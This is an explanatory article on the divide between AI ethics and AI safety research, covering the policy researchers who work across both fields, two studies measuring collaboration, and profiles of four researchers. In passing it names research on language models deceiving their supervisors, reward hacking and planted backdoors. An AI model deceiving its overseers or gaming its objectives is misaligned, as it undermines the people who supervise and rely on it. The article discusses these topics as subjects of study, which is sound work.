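# AI policy researchers between AI ethics and AI safety

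## The two camps and the policy researchers between them

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research and advocacy that deal with harm from artificial intelligence. AI ethics centres on issues raised by AI systems in use, including fairness, accountability, labour and surveillance. AI safety centres on preventing severe harm from highly capable AI, including the loss of human control over it. Each field has its own venues, funders and priorities, which makes it a camp even if the people in it reject the label. Policy researchers work on the audits, reporting duties and legal thresholds that governments apply to AI companies. Observers disagree about which camp a given policy researcher belongs to, so these researchers' work is a good way to test whether the distinction still matters when laws are written.

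### What each camp studies and where it came from

A researcher in AI ethics might measure whether a face recognition system makes more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, or ask what people can do when software rejects their loan applications. A researcher in AI safety might test whether a language model will deceive the people supervising it, or study a model's internal computations to work out why it gave a particular answer.

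In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the wording of 1,775 ethics papers with that of 1,780 safety papers. Racial disparity, injustice and facial recognition came up almost only in the ethics papers, and catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers planted in a model) almost only in the safety papers. Some of this contrast comes from the sample, since all the ethics papers came from two conferences with "ethics" or "fairness" in their names. The two sets also had much in common, including work on opaque models, misleading benchmarks and weak governance, but more than 95% of the papers did not engage with the other field in any depth.

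Both fields have taken their present form since the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how society and technology shape each other. Its two main conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), both date from 2018. Researchers in this tradition usually attribute a system's bias to inequality in the society its data and purpose came from. They seek remedies through regulation, institutions, and giving the people affected a say, as well as through changes to the code.

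AI safety has different origins, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned this worry into an engineering agenda of five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (a system scoring well on its objective in a way its designers did not intend), supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check, safe exploration, and reliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. Much of the field's money came from effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Much of the field's discussion took place outside universities, in what Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's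 insularity* describes as an intellectual ecosystem of its own.

The names "AI ethics" and "AI safety" describe the two camps poorly. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety should mean preventing harm from AI, which would include work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They find that many safety researchers treat those subjects as marginal. This boundary affects whom officials regard as safety experts and invite to speak. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) add that concern for future generations is an ethical position, and that discrimination in policing is a safety issue for the person the police stop. They also doubt that there are only two camps, because people's views on open models, the power of large companies and the pace of progress do not fit neatly into either one.

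### The distraction argument and its converse

The main complaint from AI ethics is that talk of distant catastrophe distracts from present harm. Attention, research money and regulators' time are limited, and warnings about uncontrollable machines use up some of each. Those warnings are speculative, whereas faulty systems already deprive people of benefits, job offers and sometimes their liberty. On this view, even sincere warnings delay help for the people worst affected.

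This complaint is older than ChatGPT. In October 2016, Crawford and Calo wrote in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that hospitals and courts were already using autonomous systems, although there was no agreed method for assessing their lasting effects on people. They argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of such systems. The tone was sharper by 2023, when a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how societies assess risk, quotes and disputes that editorial. When AI scientists and executives signed a statement on extinction risk that May, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), called it "self-serving hype" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. The charge of self-interest has some logic. As Bristow and colleagues explain,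 an executive who warns that AI could end the world also advertises how powerful the product is, and can welcome rules for future machines while avoiding rules on copyright, pay and data now.

The converse argument is that present harms are small compared with a possible catastrophe. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity. He notes that on many theories of value, even a small reduction in these risks has enormous expected value (the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability). With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and far more if future generations count.

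Critics dispute both numbers in the multiplication, the probability of catastrophe and the size of the stake. Many in AI ethics regard the probability of uncontrollable AI as negligible for the foreseeable future, and object to people who put numbers on it without evidence. Bristow and colleagues treat this disagreement about probability as one of the causes of the dispute between the two camps. On the size of the stake, Harris's *Summary*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, reports Thorstad's finding that the case for reducing existential risk is weaker when the risk is high. If every century is very dangerous, humanity will probably perish in a later century even if it survives this one, so surviving this one adds only a short future. To argue that the stake is enormous, one has to assume that the danger will fall sharply at some point.

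Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, expected each camp to accuse the other of stealing attention, but found that requests for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Häggström places himself mostly on the safety side, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly found that ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright. Safety researchers typically rank their own concerns higher without dismissing those of ethics researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom Häggström quotes, called the replacement of humans as the leading intelligence a more serious threat than discrimination, but said that discrimination needs urgent attention. Such a ranking can still marginalize ethics researchers, who complain that safety researchers have ignored their expertise and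 dismissed their subjects as pet issues. Safety researchers also complain that they were ridiculed when they had hoped for an argument.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI catastrophe, some about present harms, some about benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people more likely to think AI capable of catastrophe, with no consistent drop in concern about present harms. In one study, they lowered ratings of how serious the impact of present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but a larger follow-up did not reproduce this. These results are fairly good evidence about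 public opinion, but not about how a foundation divides its grants or a minister's office divides its time, where the complaint about distraction matters most for policy.

### The pause letter

The quarrel reached a wide public with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic material, an auditing and certification system, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

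FLI's staff cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, to support the claim that AI poses profound risks. All four objected within days. In a statement that appears in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the recommendations and pointed out that they had proposed some of them first, including watermarking. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals. In the summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they ask regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

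Mitchell went further in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters. Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. FLI answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff called discrimination, misinformation and damage to labour deeply concerning, said present and future dangers were "not mutually exclusive", and listed measures against present harms that FLI had supported, including the EU's AI Act.

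The two sides wanted some of the same rules but disagreed about the account of danger that accompanied them. Signing the letter also did not mean that someone cared little about present harms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who had co-written a 2019 paper on bridging near-term and long-term concerns about AI, signed it and explained why in a BBC interview, which is listed in CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*. No pause followed. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026, staff at several AI companies were making a milder request than a pause, asking Washington to support an international effort to build tools the world could use to pace AI development.

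### What policy researchers do

People who sign an open letter can ask for audits without specifying the details. Policy researchers work out who audits whom, with what access, how often, and what happens to a company that fails. Four tasks take up much of their time.

Policy researchers help draft bill text. A legislator's aide may want a definition of the models that a bill should cover, and the researcher might suggest a compute threshold (an amount of computation used in training, above which legal duties apply), a level of company revenue, or a list of uses such as hiring and lending. The researcher needs to check each option for loopholes, such as whether a firm could train a model in two stages and report only the second.

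Answering consultations is steadier work. An agency publishes draft rules or a list of questions with a deadline, and the researcher writes a response, often under the employer's name. Agencies usually publish the responses, so they are among the best records of what a researcher or institution wants.

Researchers who design tests have to decide what to measure, what a tester needs to see inside the company, and what result should cause alarm. When they brief officials, they have to explain all this, sometimes in under an hour, to people who handle many other subjects.

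AI policy researchers work for think tanks such as RAND in the United States and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, university centres such as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, advocacy groups, the policy teams of AI companies, and governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A notice for a talk at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, describes the AI safety community as dispersed through the tech industry, academia and policy organisations. Researchers' employers limit what they can do in public. A civil servant usually cannot sign a campaign letter, while a think-tank researcher can but has funders to consider.

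The motive behind a legal clause is often not clear from its wording. A clause that requires a company to admit an outside auditor can read the same whether its author was concerned about discrimination or biological weapons. Two researchers could support that clause but disagree about what the auditor should look for. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers treat governance mainly as a way to assign liability and keep companies accountable, while safety papers treat it mainly as a way to keep systems robust and reliable.

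### What can cross the boundary

People use "bridging" the camps to mean several different things. A person can bridge them by publishing in both fields or by taking a job in the other one. An institution can do so by taking on the other camp's subject. Bristow and colleagues recommend a version of this in which separate teams handle separate concerns, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that groups can share a building or a conference for years and still talk past each other. A policy instrument, meaning a specific tool such as an audit duty or a watermarking rule, bridges the camps when people in both support it, even if they never meet. A coalition does so when members of both camps sign the same text. In October 2023, for example, FLI and the youth organisation Encode Justice published a joint letter on AI licensing with a title about addressing both present harms and emerging threats.

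None of these movements guarantees another. A researcher can change jobs and leave both employers as they were, and a coalition can break up as soon as its bill passes. To learn whether policy work wears the distinction away, one has to put four questions to each case:

1. Do people from both camps want the same instrument?
2. Do they write or sign together?
3. Do they put the same harms first?
4. Do they accept each other as independent?

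The pause letter shows how the answers can differ. The *Stochastic Parrots* authors and FLI both wanted watermarking, so the answer to the first question is yes. The four authors still rejected the letter, because signing a text means endorsing its account of the problem as well as its remedies. Two groups that rank harms differently can still sign the same letter if it names both their worries, each signing because of its own.

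People who agree about harms may still disagree about which policy to use. Two people may both put discrimination first, yet one may want audits of face recognition and the other a ban. The one who wants a ban may see audits as a way of making the technology respectable.

Independence is another separate matter, which depends on who pays a researcher and who grants access to the systems under study. Part of Mitchell's objection to the letter was about independence, specifically whose interests the text served, and better recommendations would not have answered it. Someone can also trust an opponent's independence but reject the opponent's proposals.

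The first two of the four questions are also easier to answer than the others, because bills, consultation responses and lists of signatories are public and provide plenty of evidence. The other two depend on how people rank harms and whom they judge to be independent. People mostly publish those views when they are annoyed, so a lack of open complaint is weak evidence of trust.

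## Two studies of how often ethics and safety researchers work together

Most accounts of the split between AI ethics and AI safety come from people who have taken a side. Two studies have tried to measure it. In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller counted who writes papers with whom. In March 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh released a study, since revised, of how much each field's papers engage with the other's ideas. Both studies found a large gap, but some of the figures make it look larger than it is, and neither study covers policy work.

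### Sorting authors by keyword

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences were general ones on machine learning or language processing, and three specialised in ethics or in secure and trustworthy AI. They listed 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing", and kept every paper that matched at least one. In a trial on 225 papers whose subject they already knew, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. They therefore used a language model to remove papers whose titles and abstracts were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

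Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of keywords it matched. A score of 1 made it a pure safety paper, 0 a pure ethics paper, and anything in between a mixed paper. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of the author's papers together. For the network analysis, they dropped authors with only one paper, which left 4,564. Of these, 27% were pure safety, 22% pure ethics and 51% mixed.

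About half of the people with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. This counts against the claim that the split is deep, but one stray keyword in one paper is enough to label someone "mixed", and that becomes likelier the more they publish. The lists also overlap, with "AI transparency" on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list. Most of the policy terms, including "AI governance", "AI regulation" and "algorithmic audit", are on the ethics list, so a researcher who writes about regulating existential risk would be labelled mixed, whichever field they identify with.

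### What the network figures measure

In a co-authorship network, a tie joins two people who have written a paper together. Homophily is the share of ties that join members of the same group. Roytburg and Miller report a homophily of 83.1%. Whether that is high depends on the share expected by chance. Researchers usually estimate this by keeping all the ties, reassigning the group labels at random many times, and recalculating homophily each time. The average result is called the shuffled baseline.

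Suppose, for example, that Ana, Ben and Cleo work on ethics, and Dev, Eli and Fay work on safety. Each has written with both colleagues in their own camp, and Cleo has also written with Dev. Six of the seven ties are inside a camp, so homophily is 6/7, or 86%. If the labels are shuffled at random, two of the other five people will share Ana's label, and the same is true for everyone else. Any given tie therefore has a two-in-five chance of joining people with matching labels, which makes the baseline 40%, far below 86%.

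The other measures concern paths, which are chains of co-authors. Ana can reach Dev in two steps, through Cleo, and Eli in three. People are harder to reach across the two camps than chance would predict. Five of the nine possible pairs of one ethics researcher and one safety researcher (56%) are within two steps of each other. With shuffled labels, the expected figure would be 73%, because 11 of the 15 possible pairs in the whole network are that close.

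Every shortest path between the camps also includes Cleo or Dev, mostly because they are in the middle of the network. If the labels were random, 87% of the shortest paths between people with different labels would still include one of them.

| Measure | Example | Example, shuffled | Roytburg and Miller | Roytburg and Miller, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties inside one camp (homophily) | 86% | 40% | 83.1% | about 50% (estimate) |
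| Cross-camp pairs within reach | 56% (two steps) | 73% | 16.9% (five steps) | 21.5% |
| Shortest cross-camp paths through the best-connected people | 100% (Cleo or Dev) | 87% | 58.0% (top 1% of authors) | 52.9% |

### How deep the split is

The homophily figure is the strongest evidence for a split. Roytburg and Miller report that it is well above chance but do not give the chance figure, which their other results imply is about 50%. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their ties inside their own camp and ethics researchers had 68.2%, which is possible only if safety researchers account for roughly 55% of all the ends of ties and ethics researchers for 45%. Joining those ends at random would pair people from the same camp about half the time.

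However, part of the difference between 50% and 83.1% comes from the method. An author's label depends on the keywords in their papers, and co-authors share papers. When two people write an ethics paper together, that paper makes both more likely to be labelled as ethics authors. A pure ethics author and a pure safety author can never appear as co-authors in these data, because any joint paper must match a keyword from at least one list, which makes at least one of them mixed. Shuffling breaks the link between labels and shared papers, so the baseline leaves this effect out. Labelling each person by the papers they wrote without the other would be fairer.

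The figures for reach are weaker evidence. Within five steps, 16.9% of cross-camp pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks. But only 15.0% of ethics pairs were connected within five steps, compared with 23.6% of safety pairs. An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a random safety researcher than of a random colleague in ethics. Much of the distance between the camps seems to come from ethics researchers being loosely connected in general. Cross-camp pairs were the least connected at three steps, at 1.8% compared with 2.3% for ethics pairs, but at seven steps the gap between cross-camp pairs and the average same-camp pair was no longer statistically significant.

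The 21.5% is also an odd baseline because it is higher than the 19.3% average for pairs inside a camp. The shuffling probably gave camp labels to some of the mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore more co-authors. If so, part of the gap between 21.5% and 16.9% is unrelated to the camps.

The claim that a few people connect the two fields is the weakest of the three. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two camps, compared with 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. For the top 5%, the figures were 88.1% and 86.4%. In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, Roytburg and Miller write that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but the underlying result is about authors, and random labels reproduce nearly all of it. They also call the bridges fragile because the share of paths through the top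 1% fell to zero when they removed the 100 best-connected authors, but it also fell to zero in the shuffled networks.

Even so, researchers clearly tend to write with people who use the same vocabulary. Co-authorship also misses some contact, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, because two people can read and cite each other for years without writing a paper together.

### Four modes of engagement

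Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the content of papers, which picks up some of the contact that co-authorship misses. They distinguish four ways in which a researcher can respond to the tensions between the fields:

- **Radical confrontation** is an active effort to discredit the other side. It can expose hidden assumptions about what counts as evidence, but it can also turn into personal attack.
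- **Disengagement** is a refusal to deal with the substance of the other side's position, for instance by treating the dispute as a distraction from technical work.
- **Compartmentalized coexistence** is a live-and-let-live arrangement. Each side follows its own agenda and acknowledges the other only in general terms.
- **Critical bridging** means setting out the disagreements openly while looking for problems on which both sides can work.

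They sorted their 3,555 papers by having a language model, GPT-6 Luna, give each one two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measured how directly the paper dealt with the other field's positions, and the integration score measured how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high. They left out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
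|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 |

The 95.4% figure does not necessarily show disengagement, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define as a deliberate refusal, because a paper also gets low scores if it is simply about something else. Someone who proposes a faster way to find bias in a dataset has no particular reason to discuss loss of control. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. There is also no equivalent of the shuffled baseline, so it is hard to know whether 95.4% is unusual without the same count for another pair of neighbouring fields, such as cardiology and public health.

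The scores are somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves, 172 that it had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 that it had called disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons where the scores differed and changed their own scores when persuaded, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The later figures partly reflect how persuasive the model's reasons were, so the earlier ones are a better guide to its reliability. If even 3% of the papers the model called disengaged were misclassified, about 100 more would belong with the 163 in the three rare modes.

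Those 163 papers still give some idea of where the fields overlap. Bridging papers often dealt with the values that AI systems should follow. About 31% of them discussed moral reasoning as a remedy, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making systems robust against attack, while 20% of disengaged papers did. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a second model to record the position that the 163 papers took each time they discussed a risk or a remedy. The papers endorsed it in 71% of cases, accepted it with conditions in 26%, and contested it in only 1.4%. Even researchers who reject the other field's framing seem to accept many of the specific dangers and remedies.

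### Two meanings of weak governance

On governance, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about poor coordination between countries, conflicts between jurisdictions and a lack of common standards. But ethics researchers look to governance for accountability, so they typically see it as failing when a system harms someone and nobody has to answer for it. Safety researchers look to it for reliability, and typically see it as failing when a developer releases a system that does not behave dependably or that other people can easily misuse.

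The two groups therefore propose different remedies. Ethics researchers have developed tests for bias, datasheets (records of where a dataset came from and what it contains) and model cards (short descriptions of a model's intended uses and limits). Safety researchers have developed risk assessment frameworks and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). Ethics researchers tend to ask who is liable for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, while safety researchers tend to ask what a malicious user could do with them. Two government advisers could agree that governance is weak and still draft different bills, one making companies pay for harm and the other requiring them to test before release.

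Public oversight, including audits and incident reports, came up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from safety but only 1 of the 21 from ethics. It also came up in 7 of the 26 confrontational papers from ethics. The numbers are small, but ethics researchers who write about both oversight and AI safety seem to criticise the safety field more often than they look for common ground with it, even though audits look like an obvious point of agreement.

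### Evidence from outside research papers

Both studies count research papers, and their samples overlap because both include the two main ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. Neither systematically covers the think-tank reports, consultation responses, bill text and testimony that make up much of policy researchers' work. If a think-tank analyst and a civil rights lawyer draft a clause together, neither dataset records it. The studies could therefore be a poor guide to collaboration on policy, even if they are right about academic research.

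For *Studying People to Study AI*, which appeared in August 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto and McGill surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17. A survey can reach people who rarely publish at conferences. The study was mainly about research with human participants, but it treated the 25 governance researchers in the survey as a separate group. Of the 93 experts surveyed, 77 said they worked in more than one research area. Governance researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly more than technical researchers did, which fits the idea that policy work brings people into contact with other fields.

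Experts in the survey also rated four scenarios, including biased decisions, the erosion of human skills and human extinction. They rated both biased decisions and extinction as high risks, and technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers largely agreed on how serious each scenario was. Governance researchers differed mainly in rating the scenarios as more imminent. This is encouraging for those who hope the two camps can agree, but the sample probably overstates agreement because the researchers recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the two fields together. The survey also grouped experts by the kind of work they do, so its groups do not match the two camps.

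Three other studies from 2026 looked at policy documents or testimony. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, analysed 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. They used a language model's classifications to find which of 24 risks each document covered. Unfair discrimination appeared in 87 documents, dangerous capabilities in 123, and AI pursuing its own goals in 38. Security weaknesses in AI systems, which do not belong clearly to either camp, appeared in 332. Federal officials and legislators evidently write about the concerns of both camps, although these totals do not show how often both appear in the same document. Governance failure, which worries both ethics and safety researchers, had one of the highest counts, at 267, but MIT's *AI Governance Map*, part of the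 project that supplied the classifications, carries a warning that the model did not understand this category well enough for the result to be usable.

State governments have leaned further towards ethics. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of 18 state AI committees, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 61% of the reports, and unequal performance across groups in 50%. Three of the 18 mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. That last risk came up in 48% of the research sources they used for comparison. A policy researcher working for one of these committees would have spent more time on ethics subjects, whatever their background.

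Neither of these document counts identifies who wrote the documents. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) does name individuals, listing the witnesses at six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted them by sector and found that the technology industry dominated. People from different camps also testified together. At the last hearing, Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, appeared alongside Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. But Senate staff choose the witnesses, so a shared hearing is weaker evidence of cooperation than a paper or letter that two people decided to write together.

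## Researchers counted on both sides: Raji, Toner, Narayanan and Nelson

A researcher can support a camp's policies, work with its members or share its beliefs about AI without doing the other two. This makes Deborah Raji, Helen Toner, Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson hard to assign to one camp. All four are credited in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) or its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which give governments a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Their own publications give quite different accounts of what is wrong with AI.

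### Raji on systems that do not work

Deborah Raji is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, best known for her research on audits. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that debates about AI usually skip the question of whether a product works. Raji and her three co-authors selected 283 cases from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies. In each case, which dated from 2012 to 2021, a failure of the technology had caused the harm. In one, a Michigan system called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of the people accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

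Some of the products were meant to do something impossible, such as detecting criminality from a person's face. Others failed because they were badly engineered, were used in conditions their makers had not foreseen, or could not do all that their sellers claimed. Raji and her co-authors saw a practical advantage in looking at failure first, because a regulator has to weigh a working product's benefits against its harms, whereas a product that does not work should not be on the market.

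They applied this criticism to both camps. They called the fear of losing control of AI extremely premature, because worrying that a system will pursue the wrong goal too well assumes that developers can make it pursue a goal at all. They also wrote that fairness researchers often try to balance fairness against accuracy, which assumes that the system was accurate to begin with. Auditors of hiring software check whether enough people from protected groups pass, but rarely whether the software can identify good candidates.

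The criticism of fairness research has aged better than the criticism of safety research. Bengio and colleagues reported that by February 2026 leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, although they still failed at some simple tasks. That progress does not help a benefits office whose fraud detector accuses the wrong people. Unreliable systems can also be dangerous. Many safety researchers worry because developers cannot be sure of giving a capable system the goal they intend, so evidence that AI systems fail to follow instructions supports part of their case.

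Raji has also worked on the safety camp's own problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the five problems in Amodei and colleagues' 2016 agenda with real failures. Its example for safe exploration, which concerns harm done while a system is still learning, is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The operator had been looking at a phone, and Uber's managers rarely reviewed operators' behaviour, although they could. The official investigators blamed the company's inadequate safety culture. Raji and Dobbe concluded that the agenda described a range of real problems but needed a "sociotechnical" framing, one that includes the people, organisations and rules around a system. A few chosen cases cannot show how often management is to blame, but they show that a better learning algorithm would have left part of the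 problem in place.

In September 2023 Raji attended the first of Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's AI forums in Washington. According to Best of AI's *An inside look at Congress’s first AI regulation forum* (2023), a summary of an interview she gave to MIT Technology Review, she thought that technology executives had exaggerated what AI could do and that the forum needed more people from outside the companies. Someone could make this complaint about who advises Congress and still support every test and audit that safety researchers want.

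She then joined the writing group of the 2025 safety report, alongside people from the Centre for the Governance of AI and Epoch AI, which both study advanced AI. This is good evidence that she was willing to work with them, but not that she had changed her mind about loss of control, since the report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent any individual writer's views.

### Toner and the OpenAI board

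Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) when she joined OpenAI's board in 2021. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

Many commentators described the dismissal as an attempt by effective altruists to slow AI down. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the largest funder linked to effective altruism. The funder had drawn suspicion a month before the dismissal, when Politico reported that it was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, relayed critics'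 fear that a focus on long-term risks would divert Congress from rules that would restrain companies sooner.

The board, however, gave a reason about honesty towards directors. A director with no interest in extinction risk could have voted the same way, so the vote is weak evidence of Toner's beliefs, and a former employer is even weaker evidence. Her public work since then has put her in contact with both camps. She testified to the Senate in 2024 at the same hearing as Margaret Mitchell, and Bengio and colleagues list her among the informal reviewers of the 2026 report. She has written with Zachary Arnold about a policy agenda that both camps could support.

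### Narayanan on AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, popularised the phrase "snake oil" for AI products that cannot do what their sellers promise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), he and Sayash Kapoor argued against seeing AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They use the phrase as a description of AI now, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it, and a reader could accept the description but doubt the prediction.

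The prediction depends on how long a technology takes to spread. In his slides for a talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, early adoption, and people's later adaptation to the products. A language model is a method, and a code editor built on it is a product. Individuals first use the editor to make simple apps, and people reorganise their work around it only later. Each stage can be slow even if the models improve quickly, and high test scores do not prove that a product is useful.

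The speed of adoption so far is some evidence against this. Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. But those figures measure early adoption, and Narayanan's argument depends at least as much on the later stage.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical review by oliviahelens, summarizes Narayanan and Kapoor's policy recommendations. They want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty about AI and to prepare for catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. They oppose drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI, because those measures will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

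People worried about catastrophe also want resilience and better evidence. Bengio and colleagues have a section on resilience, which covers stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content and institutions that can respond to new threats. They also describe incident reporting as a way to gather more evidence about risks. Officials could fund all of these measures whether they expect superintelligence or think it a fantasy.

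One of the essay's critics has come close to that position. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety discussion takes place, argues that gradual effects do not make a technology continuous with earlier ones. Yet the writer thinks the essay's policy conclusions may be correct, for nearly the opposite reason. Because AI is not normal, the writer argues, it is even more important that defences keep pace with attackers.

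The main dispute is over drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor stress the harm of restricting a technology that turns out to be normal. Someone who gives superintelligence even a modest probability also has to consider the harm of failing to restrict it, and resilience is little use against a disaster that leaves nobody to recover. The strength of the argument against drastic measures therefore depends on how confident one is that AI will turn out to be normal.

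They are not sceptical of all regulation. A review on the law site Jotwell points out that the essay's argument does not apply to laws on the harms of existing systems, such as deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage.

### Nelson, Lazar and the meaning of safety

Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, led the White House's work on the non-binding 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Its first principle, "Safe and Effective Systems", already used the word "safe". *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) explains that safety in the Blueprint includes limits on data use, independent audits of AI companies and action against discrimination. When Nelson later argued about the word, she was therefore partly defending how her own government had used it.

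She made that argument in July 2023 with Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, in "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", an editorial in *Science*. They noted that companies and governments were investing heavily in AI safety and that the prevailing agenda was technical. In his note on the editorial, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar explains that an AI system is part of a larger system of people and institutions, so its risks have to be studied within that larger system.

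The third step is historical. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes a passage in which Lazar and Nelson cite years of research showing that people who want money or influence use digital technologies in ways that damage democracy, justice and people's rights, unless someone stops them. On this view, work on AI safety has to protect those values as well. Suppose a model follows its owner's instructions perfectly, and the owner tells it to identify employees who might start a union. The employees could be harmed even though the model has not malfunctioned.

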